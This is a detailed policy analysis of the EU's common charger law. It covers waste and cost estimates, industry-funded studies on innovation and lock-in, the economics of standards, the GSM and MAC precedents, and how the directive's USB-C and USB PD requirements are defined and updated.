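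The estimate that a common charger policy would avoid about 29,000 tonnes of waste a year starts with 12,000 tonnes from phone chargers and about 24,000 from the chargers of other portable devices, including laptops. It assumes that the policy would remove the need for 80% of the power supplies shipped with these products, and 80% of 36,000 tonnes is about 29,000. The 80% figure is given without evidence, and it leaves little room for people who buy a charger separately.

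This does not account for most of the gap. Even with the Commission's figure of a 61% saving for unbundled phones, ECOS's method would give about 22,000 tonnes. The larger difference is in what each side counted. The Commission credited the law only with changes that companies would not have made anyway, and only with waste avoided by 2030. It also assumed that people would keep buying about 130 million blocks a year separately, more than twice the number that unbundling would remove from boxes. ECOS compared a world with today's chargers to one with a fifth as many. Its number is better read as an upper limit on what could eventually be saved than as a forecast.

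The group's legal proposal was more carefully worked out. McAlister and Oldyrevas wanted the Commission to amend the EU's ecodesign rules for external power supplies rather than the Radio Equipment Directive. The ecodesign rules set requirements, such as energy efficiency, for the charging block, so they can cover products that have no radio. McAlister and Oldyrevas listed shavers, cordless tools and vacuum cleaners among the products that could share a charger, up to 100 watts.

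They also drafted the amendment, whose main clause would have required companies to sell power supplies separately from the products they charge. A shop could deliver one with a phone only if the customer directly asked for it. This is stricter than the Commission's unbundling rule, because a customer who said nothing would get no charger.

ECOS's package included USB-C as the named connector, a common fast-charging method, markings on cables and efficiency limits for wireless chargers. But McAlister and Oldyrevas argued that a standard connector would not cut waste by itself, and cited the 2009 agreement as proof. The Commission's figures support that argument.

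### The assumptions that matter most

The forecast for waste depends heavily on how many people buy a block after getting a phone without one. At the consultants' figure of 57%, unbundling alone would cut waste by 2.7%. They also tested 35%, which raised the cut to 4.4%, or about 840 tonnes a year, and 70%, which lowered it to 1.8%, or about 340 tonnes.

The 57% figure came from people's answers about a hypothetical purchase, and results from real trials were mixed. In O2's British scheme, only 18% of buyers got a charger separately, far below the lowest figure the consultants tested. But a phone manufacturer told the consultants that most customers in a Russian trial bought the charger.

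The consultants made an even bolder assumption about manufacturers. They modelled every phone as sold without a charger from 2024, although the law would only require companies to offer that choice. Interviews suggested that most companies would prefer to sell a single version, without a charger. But other companies had told the same consultants that they would keep including one, and the Commission had used those answers to justify making unbundling compulsory. The Commission had also rejected a ban on selling phones with chargers because about 80% of people wanted a charger, yet its forecast assumes the same result as a ban. If half of the 60 million phones affected still came with a charger, the saving from unbundling would fall by about half.

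Option 3's estimated waste saving was 729 tonnes a year, which is 172 more than the sum of the separate savings from unbundling (507) and from USB PD with labels (50). The extra 172 tonnes, about a quarter of the total, came from the consultants' assumption that better information and compatible fast charging would reduce the share of people buying a new block from 57% to 51%. The Commission described this as an assumption and cited no trial or survey result for the size of the drop.

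The period covered also matters, and it probably makes the forecast understate the effect. People keep old chargers for years, so avoiding a charger purchase in 2029 would reduce waste mostly after 2030. Option 5 for phones was forecast to save 2,135 tonnes of material a year but only 807 tonnes of waste, and much of the difference would appear as reduced waste in later years.

For consumers, the main uncertainty is whether phone prices would fall. The consultants assumed that manufacturers would pass on the full saving from leaving out the block, but 64% of the companies they asked thought a price cut was unlikely in the short term. The cheapest block in the model cost €5.20 when included in the box. If manufacturers kept even that amount on each of the 60 million phones, consumers would lose about €310 million a year, more than the €211 million that option 5 was expected to save them.

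## The dispute over whether law should choose a connector, 2019 to 2022

The Commission's forecasts did not estimate the harm that manufacturers warned about most, the loss of future inventions. In 2019 Apple told the Commission that a common charger rule would "freeze innovation rather than encourage it", according to Daily Sabah's *Apple strikes back at EU, says universal charger will stifle innovation* (2020). In January 2020 the company added that the EU did not need a law because the industry was already moving to USB-C on either the phone or the cable, according to the news report *Apple pushes back against EU common charger, warns of innovation risks*. Both that description and the 2018 memorandum covered the iPhone.

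The worry extended beyond companies. Fraunhofer FOKUS (2020), a German research institute, described innovation versus standardisation as a central question of the study the Commission had ordered on common chargers.

Much of the evidence against a mandate came from two studies that industry paid for, both dated December 2019. Apple commissioned one from the consultancy Copenhagen Economics. Risk & Policy Analysts, which had evaluated the 2009 memorandum for the Commission, wrote the other for two industry associations, DigitalEurope and the Mobile & Wireless Forum.

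### What a delayed connector would cost

*United in Diversity*, the study for Apple (Basalisco, Dahlberg and colleagues, 2019), compared two effects of allowing only one type of connector. It estimated that, over seven years, the emissions saved if people bought fewer cables would be worth €13 million, while consumers would lose €1.5 billion if a better connector arrived late.

The consultants based the saving on a September 2019 household survey. The average household had 5.4 mobile devices and 5.6 charging cables in regular use. In 51% of households every cable had the same connector, so a mandate would change nothing there. About 20% of all households said they would probably keep fewer cables if every device took the same one, and the average would fall no lower than 4.9. They multiplied this reduction by the emissions from making a cable and by an official forecast of the price of carbon.

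They said people own several cables because they charge several devices at once or keep cables in different places. In the Commission's own model, the connector rule alone did not reduce waste, which is consistent with that explanation.

To estimate the loss, the consultants asked how large a discount people would want before accepting a device with an older type of connector. They estimated that Lightning and USB-C had been worth €14 billion to EU consumers between 2012 and 2018. The €1.5 billion figure assumes that a mandate would delay the next connector by three years. Blocking it altogether would cost almost ten times as much.

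The three-year delay and the arrival of another connector that people would value highly are both assumptions. Lightning and USB-C removed obvious faults, such as a plug that fitted only one way up. The consultants still saw room for faster charging, faster data transfer and better resistance to water and dust. In their survey, 85% of people were at least somewhat interested in further improvements, but people can easily express interest in an improvement that nobody has described or priced.

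The comparison also leaves out most of what consumers would gain. Basalisco and colleagues set the €1.5 billion against carbon savings only, without counting cheaper cables or the convenience of sharing them. By the Commission's estimates, adding the connector to the rest of its package was worth €281 million a year to consumers, or nearly €2 billion over seven years before discounting. That is about as large as the loss Apple's consultants predicted. Their figure comes to little more than €3 per person over the seven years.

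### How much inconvenience there was

Basalisco and colleagues wrote that only 0.4% of EU consumers regularly had a significant problem because the available charger did not fit their phone. They got this figure by multiplying two results from the survey that Ipsos had run for the Commission, in which 4% of people often found only incompatible chargers and 9% said that this regularly caused them a significant issue. Multiplying the two is valid only if people who often have the problem are no more likely than anyone else to be bothered by it. The true share is therefore probably higher, though it can't exceed 4%.

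DigitalEurope's study included a YouGov survey of 6,120 people in twelve EU countries. In the previous year, 42% had been unable to charge their phone at least once because the only charger they could borrow had a different connector. This had happened to 10% at least six times. The study concluded that very few people had a real problem, but its 42% was higher than the Commission's figure of 37% who had encountered only incompatible chargers over two years.

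YouGov also asked whether people would still want a common connector if it had drawbacks. On innovation, 63% would want one even if it prevented the development of chargers or phones with better speed, performance or looks. Only 31% would accept all eight drawbacks on the list, which included higher prices and a greater risk of unsafe counterfeits. Both sides could find support in these answers.

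The study argued that a single large market for USB-C chargers would increase the counterfeit risk by attracting manufacturers who cut corners on safety. The European Commission expected the risk to fall slightly, because iPhone owners would buy fewer separate cables and so fewer substandard ones.

### Space inside the phone

Apple gave Basalisco and colleagues measurements showing that USB-C takes up 69% more space inside a device than Lightning, which leaves less room for the battery and other parts. Manufacturers with their own connectors also told the Commission that those connectors were thinner or lighter.

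The European Commission answered by comparing two phones. Xiaomi's Mi 11 Lite, with a USB-C port, was 6.81 mm thick, while the 2020 iPhone SE, with a Lightning port, was 7.3 mm thick. A USB-C port evidently does not force a phone to be thicker than an iPhone. But the phones differed in many other ways, and the iPhone SE reused the body of a 2017 model, so the comparison cannot be used to measure how much battery the larger port displaces. A fair test would need two versions of the same phone, one with each port, which neither side produced.

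### The market's own move to USB-C

DigitalEurope had better evidence for its claim that USB-C was winning without a law. Its consultants counted the new models released worldwide by Samsung, Huawei, LG and Xiaomi, which together sold almost 80% of the Android phones in Europe. The share with a USB-C port rose from 3% in 2015 to 68% in 2019, and every model above €300 had one.

The consultants then forecast the mix of chargers and cables that people would own in 2025. If people replaced their phones every 30 months, USB-C would make up 80% of the stock and micro-USB 1%. If they replaced them every three years and manufacturers adopted USB-C more slowly, USB-C would make up 72% and micro-USB 8%. Lightning would make up about a fifth in both cases.

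The Commission made a similar forecast, so the dispute was about whether the last fifth justified a law. It also feared that other manufacturers would introduce their own connectors if the EU did nothing after the voluntary approach fell short. This was unlikely for connectors, since companies were abandoning their own designs, but more plausible for charging protocols. Huawei already had its own fast-charging protocol, with 22% of the market.

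### One company's refusal

The Commission wrote that only one manufacturer would have to change its phones to comply, because the rest of the market was already moving to USB-C. It considered this a reason for the mandate, since the cost would fall on a company that already used USB-C in some of its other products. That company, Apple, had also helped design the connector. It supplied 18 of the 79 experts in the group that wrote the specification, according to Basalisco and colleagues.

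DigitalEurope drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Its consultants argued that a law distorts competition if it costs one company and its accessory makers far more than their rivals. They also identified about 30 small European phone companies, many selling niche products such as phones for elderly people, that would find a redesign harder to afford than Apple would. The Commission replied that none of the European manufacturers it had identified used a proprietary connector. Some still sold micro-USB models and would have to change them sooner than planned.

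A milder law could have required an adaptor in every iPhone box. The Commission rejected this because people lose adaptors and many would never use them. Only 25% of respondents to its public consultation said they would be satisfied with one.

Apple had a financial reason to keep Lightning, because other companies paid it royalties to make Lightning accessories. The European Commission expected prices to fall once the royalties ended, but it could not estimate by how much because manufacturers did not provide the data. Lightning users bought 0.73 cables on average every two years, compared with 0.51 for owners of all brands. At the prices in the Commission's model, Lightning cost each of these users about €8 extra every two years.

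DigitalEurope predicted that a mandate would raise prices because USB-C connectors cost more to make than Lightning ones. But a part that costs less to make can still sell for more if one company controls who may make it.

### Stranded accessories and lock-in

Basalisco and colleagues estimated that people in the EU were using about a billion charging cables, of which 19% had a Lightning plug. Both industry studies warned that these cables, along with Lightning docks and speakers, would not work with a new USB-C phone. If each of the roughly 190 million Lightning cables weighed 37 grams, as in the Commission's model, they would total about 7,000 tonnes, roughly seven times the annual waste reduction that the Commission forecast for its whole package.

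This is an upper limit on the waste from cables, because people would have thrown many of them away anyway and could keep using others with older iPhones. Charging blocks would still work with a new cable.

Apple had itself left customers with accessories that didn't fit its new devices in 2012, when it replaced the 30-pin connector with Lightning. Basalisco and colleagues acknowledged the inconvenience but argued that a company that changes connectors risks its own sales, so it will do so only if customers gain enough. They added that a change would now affect many more devices than in 2012.

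The Commission also used accessories to argue for the mandate. People who own Lightning speakers and docks have a reason to buy another iPhone even if they would prefer a different phone, an effect economists call lock-in. Apple's consultants denied that this happened, pointing out that manufacturers' market shares had changed drastically since 2010 and that an extra cable cost only 3 to 5% of the price of a device.

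Each side's case therefore depended on accessories being important in one argument and unimportant in the other. If people own valuable Lightning accessories, a mandate makes those accessories obsolete, but owning them also discourages people from changing brands. If most accessories are cheap or wireless, neither problem is large. The Commission did not measure how many people stayed with Apple because of accessories, but the low cost of cables suggests that few stayed for cables alone.

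### Why companies may not agree on a standard

Economists had studied disputes like this since the 1980s. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed products that become more valuable to each user as more people use compatible ones. A telephone is the usual example, and a charger that friends can borrow is a weaker one. They found that companies with a large network or a good reputation tend to resist compatibility, even when society would benefit overall, because compatibility lets rivals share their advantage.

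This fits Apple only loosely. The company had a strong reputation, but far fewer phones used Lightning than USB, so its customers could gain from joining the larger network. Royalties and control over the phone's design probably explain its refusal better.

A different problem can arise even when every company wants the same outcome. Suppose two companies use an old standard and could switch to a new one. The old standard is worth 4 to each company and the new one is worth 6. Either is worth 6 more if both companies use it. The table shows what one company gets.

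| | The other keeps the old standard | The other adopts the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old standard | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 |
| Adopt the new standard | 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A company that switches alone gets 6 instead of 10, so neither switches, even though each would get 12 if both did.

A law can end this trap by requiring the new standard, so that both companies switch and each gains 2. But a law can also create the trap if it requires the old standard before anyone has invented the new one. When the new one appears, the companies cannot switch even if both agree to, and each loses 2 for as long as the law stays the same.

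Companies can sometimes switch to a better standard without a law. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that identical companies with full information do not get stuck on the old one. In the example, suppose one company switches first and the other sees it. The second company gets 4 if it stays behind and 12 if it follows, so it follows. The first company can predict this, so it switches.

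Companies can still be trapped when they are unsure of each other's preferences. The first to move gets 12 if the other follows and 6 if it does not, while waiting gives it 10. Moving is worthwhile only if it thinks the chance of being followed is more than two thirds. Farrell and Saloner called the resulting failure to change "excess inertia". Talking can help when the companies share an aim, which is one reason industries have standards committees.

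In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), the same economists described the opposite mistake. An industry can abandon an old standard too quickly because new buyers ignore the harm to people who still depend on it. Owners of Lightning docks that don't fit new phones would be in that position.

Most phone makers had already moved from micro-USB to USB-C by 2020, partly through talks in the USB Implementers Forum, so they were not caught in the trap shown in the table. Apple's interests conflicted with those of the other makers, which calls for different numbers. Suppose a company's own connector is worth 4 to it and brings in another 7 from royalties and accessories. The company gets 11 by keeping that connector and 10 by joining a shared standard without royalties. A second company gets 4 if the first stays apart and 10 if it joins. Joining would raise the total from 15 to 20 but leave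 the first company 1 worse off, so it refuses however long the two negotiate. A law can produce the larger total, but only by overruling a company that is acting sensibly in its own interest.

### How strong lock-in is in practice

The best-known claim that a market can settle on an inferior standard concerns keyboards. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout outlived early typewriters because typists had learned it, employers bought machines to match, and retraining was expensive. David said a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s, was faster, and he cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed paid for retraining within ten days of full-time work.

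Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy tests and noted that Dvorak had been serving in the Navy at the time. A better-controlled government study in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak's layout. They argued more broadly that anyone who attributes an old standard's survival to market failure must show that a better standard existed and that the gain from switching would have exceeded the cost.

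By this test, charging connectors have not been hard to replace. Changing connectors mostly means buying a cable, which usually comes with a new phone, whereas changing keyboard layouts means relearning a skill. Manufacturers moved from some 30 types of charger to micro-USB and then began moving to USB-C within about ten years. The case for a mandate as a way to escape an outdated standard was therefore weak, though there was a stronger case for using one to end one company's refusal to share a good standard.

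The objection to a mandate is also stronger if people can switch connectors easily. A law that names a connector could then be harder to change than the habits and accessories that keep people using their current one.

### A binding micro-USB rule in 2009

DigitalEurope's consultants tested this objection with a thought experiment. They reasoned that if the EU had passed a law around 2014, when USB-C was new, it might have required micro-USB for every phone. The EU might then have been switching to USB-C only in late 2019, several years behind the rest of the world. They added that if such a rule had lasted long enough, Lightning and USB-C might never have been developed.

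The experiment is more realistic with an earlier date, because the Commission did threaten legislation in 2009. Micro-USB was then only two years old and the most modern USB connector, so legislators would have had good reason to choose it.

The law's effect would have depended on how it treated adaptors. With the memorandum's adaptor clause, it would have allowed USB-C phones from the start, but also Lightning ones. Without that clause, every phone would have needed a micro-USB socket. An iPhone would then have worked with a friend's charger, but Apple could have introduced Lightning in Europe only by adding a second socket, which would have taken up more space.

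USB-C would probably have been invented anyway. Companies including Apple, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Samsung designed it to carry data, video and up to 100 watts of power, which laptops needed more than phones did. The first products to use it in 2015 included Apple's MacBook, Google's Chromebook Pixel laptop and a Nokia tablet. A rule about phones would have covered none of them. It might still have slowed the work by keeping Lightning off the market, since Lightning had shown that customers liked a reversible plug and given other phone makers something to match.

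The delay to phones is a more serious risk, and its length would have depended on when the Commission acted. The EU passed the 2022 directive fourteen months after the Commission proposed it. At that pace, if the Commission had proposed a change as soon as the USB-C specification appeared in August 2014, the EU could have permitted USB-C phones by late 2015, just before they became common. But officials would have had to back a connector that no phone yet used.

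If regulators had waited for USB-C products to appear, the process would have taken longer. The Commission began consulting on the actual directive in December 2018, almost four years before it became law. A similar process starting in 2015 would have ended in 2019, the date DigitalEurope's consultants suggested. By then, two thirds of new models from the four big Android makers had USB-C. European buyers would have missed most of that change, or manufacturers would have delayed it everywhere to avoid making a separate phone for Europe.

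The objection that a mandate would have delayed USB-C holds, but the claim that USB-C would never have existed is much weaker. Timing also matters, because a 2009 mandate would have required micro-USB, which had known faults, whereas by 2021 USB-C had corrected those faults and been on sale for six years. Legislators could not be sure that nothing better would follow, but they had far more evidence about USB-C than their predecessors would have had about micro-USB.

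### Letting a standards body choose

After the Commission published its proposal, Google commissioned a study from Copenhagen Economics, *A common sense approach to the 'common charger' proposed EU regulation*. The consultancy objected mainly to how the law would pick a port. It supported unbundling, the common charging protocol and better information for buyers, and preferred to standardise the socket on the charging block. If legislators insisted on a common port for devices, it recommended that the law require companies to follow a standard chosen by the USB Implementers Forum or a European standards body. It also pointed out that the draft law cited an already outdated version of the USB-C standard.

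It estimated that this change would be worth at least €10 billion to consumers by avoiding delays. In a study for Apple two years earlier, the same consultancy had put the loss from delay at €1.5 billion. The later study covered updates to the existing standards as well as a possible "USB-D", which may explain part of the difference. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the estimates depend heavily on what the consultants assume about future inventions.

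The proposal does not depend on the €10 billion. Google's phones already used USB-C, so Google, unlike Apple, had no connector of its own to protect. Its approach would let the standard change without a new legal act, but it would also let a body in which phone and computer makers have strong influence choose the connector. If those companies could not agree, the law would have no common port to enforce. The Commission kept the connector in the law and asked for the power to update it by delegated act.

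That answers the concern about slow legislation better than the concern about incentives. A company that invents a better connector cannot test it on the European market by replacing USB-C on its phones. It must include both connectors, or persuade competitors to adopt its design and then wait for the Commission to update the rule. Competitors can develop a shared connector, as they did with USB-C, but Lightning reached customers about three years earlier because Apple needed nobody else's agreement.

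### GSM and MAC

European governments had backed common technologies before. GSM, a standard for digital mobile phones, spread across most of the world. At about the same time, the EU's predecessor made the MAC standards for satellite television compulsory, but they failed.

In the early 1980s a mobile phone from one European country often did not work in another because their analogue networks were incompatible. Engineers from national telephone operators began designing a common digital system in 1982 and tested competing radio designs before choosing one. In 1987 operators from thirteen countries signed an agreement to build networks that used the system. The same year, a European directive required governments to reserve radio frequencies for a digital service across Europe, but it left the detailed specification to the engineers, who could keep improving it.

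Operators opened the first GSM networks in 1991 and 1992. Manufacturers could design equipment for a whole continent, knowing that operators had promised to buy it. By the mid-2000s GSM accounted for roughly four fifths of the world's mobile connections.

MAC, short for Multiplexed Analogue Components, was meant to give a sharper picture than the existing PAL and SECAM systems and to lead to a European form of high-definition television, at a time when Japan was promoting its own. A 1986 directive required broadcasters to use MAC on high-power satellites built for direct reception at home, but it did not cover medium-power satellites in telecommunications frequency bands.

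The Luxembourg company SES used that gap when it launched its medium-power Astra satellite in 1988. Sky Television began broadcasting from it to Britain in PAL the following year, so viewers could keep their televisions and add a dish and a receiver. British Satellite Broadcasting followed the directive and used MAC, but it needed new receiver chips and started a year after Sky. The two broadcasters lost so much money competing that they merged in November 1990, and the merged company soon dropped MAC.

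Digital technology then overtook the high-definition version. The American company General Instrument announced an all-digital system in 1990. In 1992 the European Community nevertheless passed another directive that required HD-MAC for high-definition broadcasts that were not fully digital. The Commission gave up promoting HD-MAC the following year.

GSM had several advantages over MAC. The operators who had to pay for GSM helped design it and committed to using it. Few people owned analogue mobile phones, so GSM made little equipment obsolete, whereas almost every home had a television that worked with PAL or SECAM. GSM also gave users a noticeable benefit, since their phones worked abroad. Broadcasters cared more about reaching viewers cheaply than about the somewhat better picture MAC offered.

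GSM's success still depended partly on other countries making different choices. The United States let mobile operators choose between digital systems, and some adopted CDMA, which separates calls by giving each its own code. Europe later used a version of CDMA in its third-generation networks. If every country had required GSM's original radio design, CDMA might have had no large market where operators could show that it worked.

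In 2021, USB-C was closer to GSM than to MAC. Manufacturers had designed it together and most already used it, so the EU did not have to create demand for an untried product. But as with MAC, legislators named the technology in the law.

When the EU replaced the 1992 television directive in 1995, it took a different approach to digital broadcasts, requiring them to use a transmission system approved by a recognised European standards body but not specifying which system. Copenhagen Economics recommended much the same arrangement for charging ports in its study for Google.

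## The law as adopted and how its technical standard is updated, 2021 to 2023

By 2022 the EU institutions no longer disagreed about the connector. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, both kept the Commission's clause requiring a USB-C port. They negotiated over which other devices it should cover, how soon it should apply, and whether wireless charging needed rules too. The Council agreed its position on 26 January 2022 and Parliament on 4 May, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 June, according to European Sources Online.

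### What Parliament and the Council changed

Later that month the Council's presidency circulated the competing texts side by side in *Proposal for a directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2022). The table compares them with the final law. Periods run from the law's entry into force, except the Commission's, which run from the law's adoption.

| Issue | Commission | Council | Parliament | Final law |
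|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 7 kinds | 11 kinds at first | About 20 kinds, up to 100 watts | 13 kinds |
| Start date | 24 months | 24 months | 15 months | 24 months, or 40 for laptops |
| Wireless charging | Power to set rules | Study within 3 years, then a request for standards | Binding rules by the end of 2026 | Request for standards within 2 years, and power to set rules |
| First report on adding devices | No date | 5 years | 3 years | 3 years |
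| Report on unbundling | None | 5 years | 3 years | 4 years |

The Commission had proposed covering phones, tablets, cameras, headphones, headsets, handheld consoles and portable speakers. The Council added e-readers, keyboards, mice and portable satnavs. Parliament also wanted to include laptops, earbuds, screens, printers, digital radios, smartwatches, electronic toys, and equipment for personal care, sport and lighting. It would have exempted smartwatches and some other products that were too small for the port. It would also have required the Commission, by the end of 2026, to add every other device that could reasonably take the port.

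The Council accepted laptops and earbuds but not the rest. The final law instead requires the Commission to keep monitoring the market and to add devices where this would make charging much more convenient and reduce waste.

Because some earbuds may be too small for a port, the legislators treated earbuds and their charging case as one device, so the port can go on the case. This applies only to earbuds. Headphones that charge in a case or on a stand still need their own port if they can charge by wire.

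Parliament also wanted buyers to have the option of a device without a cable, not just without a charger. The final law only requires the Commission to study this in its report on unbundling, due by 28 December 2026. With the report, the Commission may propose a ban on selling chargers and cables together with devices.

Parliament approved the agreed text on 4 October 2022 by 602 votes to 13, with 8 abstentions. The compromise was the only amendment before the chamber, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The Council approved the text on 24 October, and the law entered into force on 27 December.

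### When a device needs fast charging over USB PD

The law requires every listed device that can charge by wire to have a USB-C port that stays accessible and working, and to charge with standard USB-C cables. A device that can charge at more than 5 volts, 3 amperes or 15 watts must also support USB PD.

A device that exceeds any one of these limits needs USB PD. Headphones that charge at 9 volts and 1.5 amperes draw only 13.5 watts, but they need USB PD because of the voltage.

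Parliament's draft would have required the fast-charging protocol in any device charging at "5 volts or higher". Ordinary USB charging runs at exactly 5 volts, so the requirement would have covered almost every device on the list, including mice. The final text restored the Commission's wording, "higher than 5 Volts".

The European Commission's 2024 guidance states that the limits refer to a device's rated values, so a brief, slight excess during charging doesn't count. But the same answer exempts a device from USB PD if its rated voltage, current or power is within the limit. Read literally, this would exempt a phone that charges at 9 volts and 3 amperes, or 27 watts, because its current does not exceed 3 amperes. Elsewhere the guidance correctly states that devices charging above 15 watts must support USB PD. Only the directive is binding.

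### Four products under the rules

The 27-watt phone therefore needs both a USB-C port and USB PD. Its maker may not slow its charging when the owner uses a suitable charger from another brand.

Suppose the maker adds its own protocol, which charges the phone at 40 watts. The guidance allows this if USB PD still delivers the "appropriate negotiated power" for the phone's charging hardware, but it does not explain how to determine what is appropriate. USB PD can carry far more than 40 watts, so the maker could probably have designed the phone to draw 40 watts that way too. A national authority would have to decide whether 27 watts over USB PD reflects a hardware limit or a restriction the maker chose.

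The directive also requires the phone's instructions to name any other charging protocol the phone supports. The Commission wrote in its guidance that manufacturers need not provide information on their own charging systems, but a careful manufacturer would still follow the directive.

A wireless keyboard that charges at 5 volts and 0.5 amperes, or 2.5 watts, must have a USB-C port, whatever the size of its battery, but need not support USB PD. The port can't be the simplified six-pin version, because the standard cited in the law allows only versions with 12, 16 or 24 pins. A keyboard that runs on disposable AA batteries is exempt, and so is a wired keyboard with no radio, because the Radio Equipment Directive does not cover it.

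The port is also compulsory on a gaming laptop that charges at 300 watts. Under the guidance, such a laptop must support USB PD up to the protocol's maximum of 240 watts, and its maker may add another socket for the full 300. The laptop must comply even though, during a demanding game, it might use so much power that a USB PD charger cannot also charge the battery.

The unbundling rule covers every charger, whether or not it uses USB-C, so if the maker sells this laptop with a 300-watt charger for the second socket, it must also offer the laptop without a charger. None of the charging rules apply to a portable computer that has a built-in power supply and plugs straight into the mains.

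The fourth product, a phone that charges only wirelessly, needs neither the port nor USB PD. Under the guidance, the common charger rules apply only to devices that can charge by wire, so the phone is also exempt from the rules on unbundling and labels. However, its owner would have to charge it more slowly and less efficiently, and could not use a cable for data.

### Why wireless charging got a separate process

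The legislators considered it too early to choose a wireless charging technology. Parliament had still wanted to require the Commission to compare the efficiency, speed and safety of the available methods, and then set binding rules by the end of 2026.

Under the final law, the Commission had until 28 December 2024 to ask a European standards body for harmonised standards on wireless charging. It first had to assess the market, including how well products from different companies worked together and how much energy they wasted. The law also lets the Commission make a wireless specification compulsory by delegated act, but sets no deadline.

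The legislators chose a specific technology for wired charging but started with standards for wireless charging. This is consistent with the state of the two markets, since most makers had settled on USB-C by 2021, while the legislators expected wireless methods might still diverge. The Commission can later impose a wireless standard without a new directive, which could end the exemption for phones without a socket.

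### A compulsory standard with a date

In the annex, the European Parliament and Council required the USB-C socket described in a specific edition of a technical standard, EN IEC 62680-1-3:2021. "EN" marks a European standard, "IEC" stands for the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes international standards for electrical equipment, and 2021 is the edition. A second standard, EN IEC 62680-1-2:2021, describes USB PD.

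The law cites a specific edition of the standard, which lawyers call a dated reference, so lawmakers know exactly which text they are making compulsory. When the standards bodies publish a new edition, the old one still applies until the law is amended. An undated reference would move to each new edition automatically, but it would let the USB Implementers Forum change what companies must do in the EU without approval from any public authority.

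The Commission stated in its guidance that these standards "are not voluntary harmonised standards", the kind that EU product laws normally rely on. Manufacturers must follow every part of them that relates to the socket or the charging protocol.

The standards bodies CEN and Cenelec objected to this departure from the EU's usual method. They said that citing a standard directly makes a voluntary document legally binding, and that citing a particular edition ties the law to technology that will soon be outdated.

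The bodies had an interest in the outcome because the usual method gives them a larger role. Their first objection is still an accurate description of the law. But under a voluntary standard, a company could have shown that its own connector also met the essential requirement, and the main purpose of the connector rule was to prevent this.

Citing a dated edition of a standard restricts manufacturers less than it first appears to. A manufacturer may use a newer edition before the law cites it, provided the product still complies with the older one. If a new edition only adds features, as USB updates often do, companies can adopt it immediately. A dated reference holds them back when the new design is incompatible with the old, as with a plug of a different shape.

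### The first update took 13 months

A change to USB passes through several bodies before it becomes EU law. The USB Implementers Forum writes the specification. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes it as an international standard, and Cenelec adopts that as a European one. The European Commission then drafts a delegated act to change the edition number in the annex, and must consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, and either can extend that period by another two. They can block the act but cannot rewrite it.

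The first update replaced the 2021 editions of both standards with the 2022 editions. Most of the dates come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 27.6.2023 amending Directive 2014/53/EU* (2023).

| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| International Electrotechnical Commission publishes the new editions | 5 September 2022 | – |
| Cenelec adopts them | 14 October 2022 | 39 |
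| European Commission sends a draft act to its expert group | 19 April 2023 | 187 |
| European Commission adopts the act | 27 June 2023 | 69 |
| Act appears in the Official Journal | 11 September 2023 | 76 |
| Act enters into force | 1 October 2023 | 20 |

The total is 391 days, or almost 13 months. The longest gap is partly due to the directive's timing, because the European Commission had no power to change the annex until 27 December 2022. It adopted the update exactly six months later.

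The table leaves out the first stage. The USB Implementers Forum published the specifications for 240-watt charging in May 2021, about 15 months before they became an international standard. The whole process took about 28 months, and more than half of that passed before the EU had a new standard to adopt.

The law was already out of date when the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed it on 23 November 2022, because Cenelec had adopted the new editions 40 days earlier. This did no harm because companies did not have to comply until December 2024. An update made after the rules took effect could be harder for manufacturers, who would need time to change products already in production. The Commission said it would decide on transition periods case by case.

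### A small amendment that changed the rules for laptops

The 2023 act changed the year in three of the annex's references from 2021 to 2022. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, explaining that the changes were limited and that it expected no significant effect.

That was reasonable for a 27-watt phone. But for a laptop that charges at 180 watts, the update raised the power that the maker had to support over USB PD from 100 watts to 180. The Commission wrote that the new limit was "very relevant for laptops". Laptop makers had two and a half years to adapt, because the rules for laptops did not start until April 2026, but the example shows that a new edition number can add a substantial obligation.

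The Commission's consultation drew only ten public responses, six of them from individual citizens. Three more comments came through its expert group, from Sweden, Denmark and ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work. ANEC (2023) welcomed the draft. National experts endorsed it unanimously, and the Commission left it unchanged.

When some governments asked whether they would also have to change their national laws, the Commission said yes, because the act amends a directive, and directives take effect through national legislation. Germany avoided repeating this work by having its law refer directly to the EU annex, so later changes apply automatically. In Ireland, ComReg now tells companies to follow the 2022 edition of the USB PD standard.

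The EU uses similar powers elsewhere. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 2.4.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2023/1804* (2025) changed the standards for wireless recharging of vehicles and for connecting them to the electricity grid.

### What replacing USB-C would require

The same power lets the Commission replace USB-C with another connector without a new directive. The power lasts for five years from 27 December 2022, and Parliament or the Council can revoke it at any time.

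When choosing a specification, the Commission must consider how widely the market has accepted it, and how far it would help consumers, reduce waste and prevent fragmentation. The law presumes that relevant European and international standards meet these aims. If no suitable standard exists, or the Commission finds that existing ones are not the best option, it may set out another specification. The preamble adds that this specification must have been developed openly and by consensus.

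The test of market acceptance is hard for a new connector to meet, because listed devices sold in the EU can include it only alongside a USB-C socket. It could still gain acceptance on other products, or outside the EU, where the directive does not apply. But a manufacturer that wants one design worldwide would have to leave it out or fit both sockets.

The 2023 update kept the same socket and added more power, so it did not test how the system would handle a new socket. The consultation responses led to no changes in the Commission's text. Replacing the socket would make existing cables obsolete and could divide manufacturers, so the 13 months it took to adopt a newer edition of the standard are a poor guide to how long a replacement would take.

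### Self-assessment and national enforcement

A manufacturer can show that a device meets the charging rules in any of three ways. It can test the device and control production itself, have an independent body examine a sample of the design, or have such a body approve its whole quality system. The first option, self-assessment, requires no outside approval.

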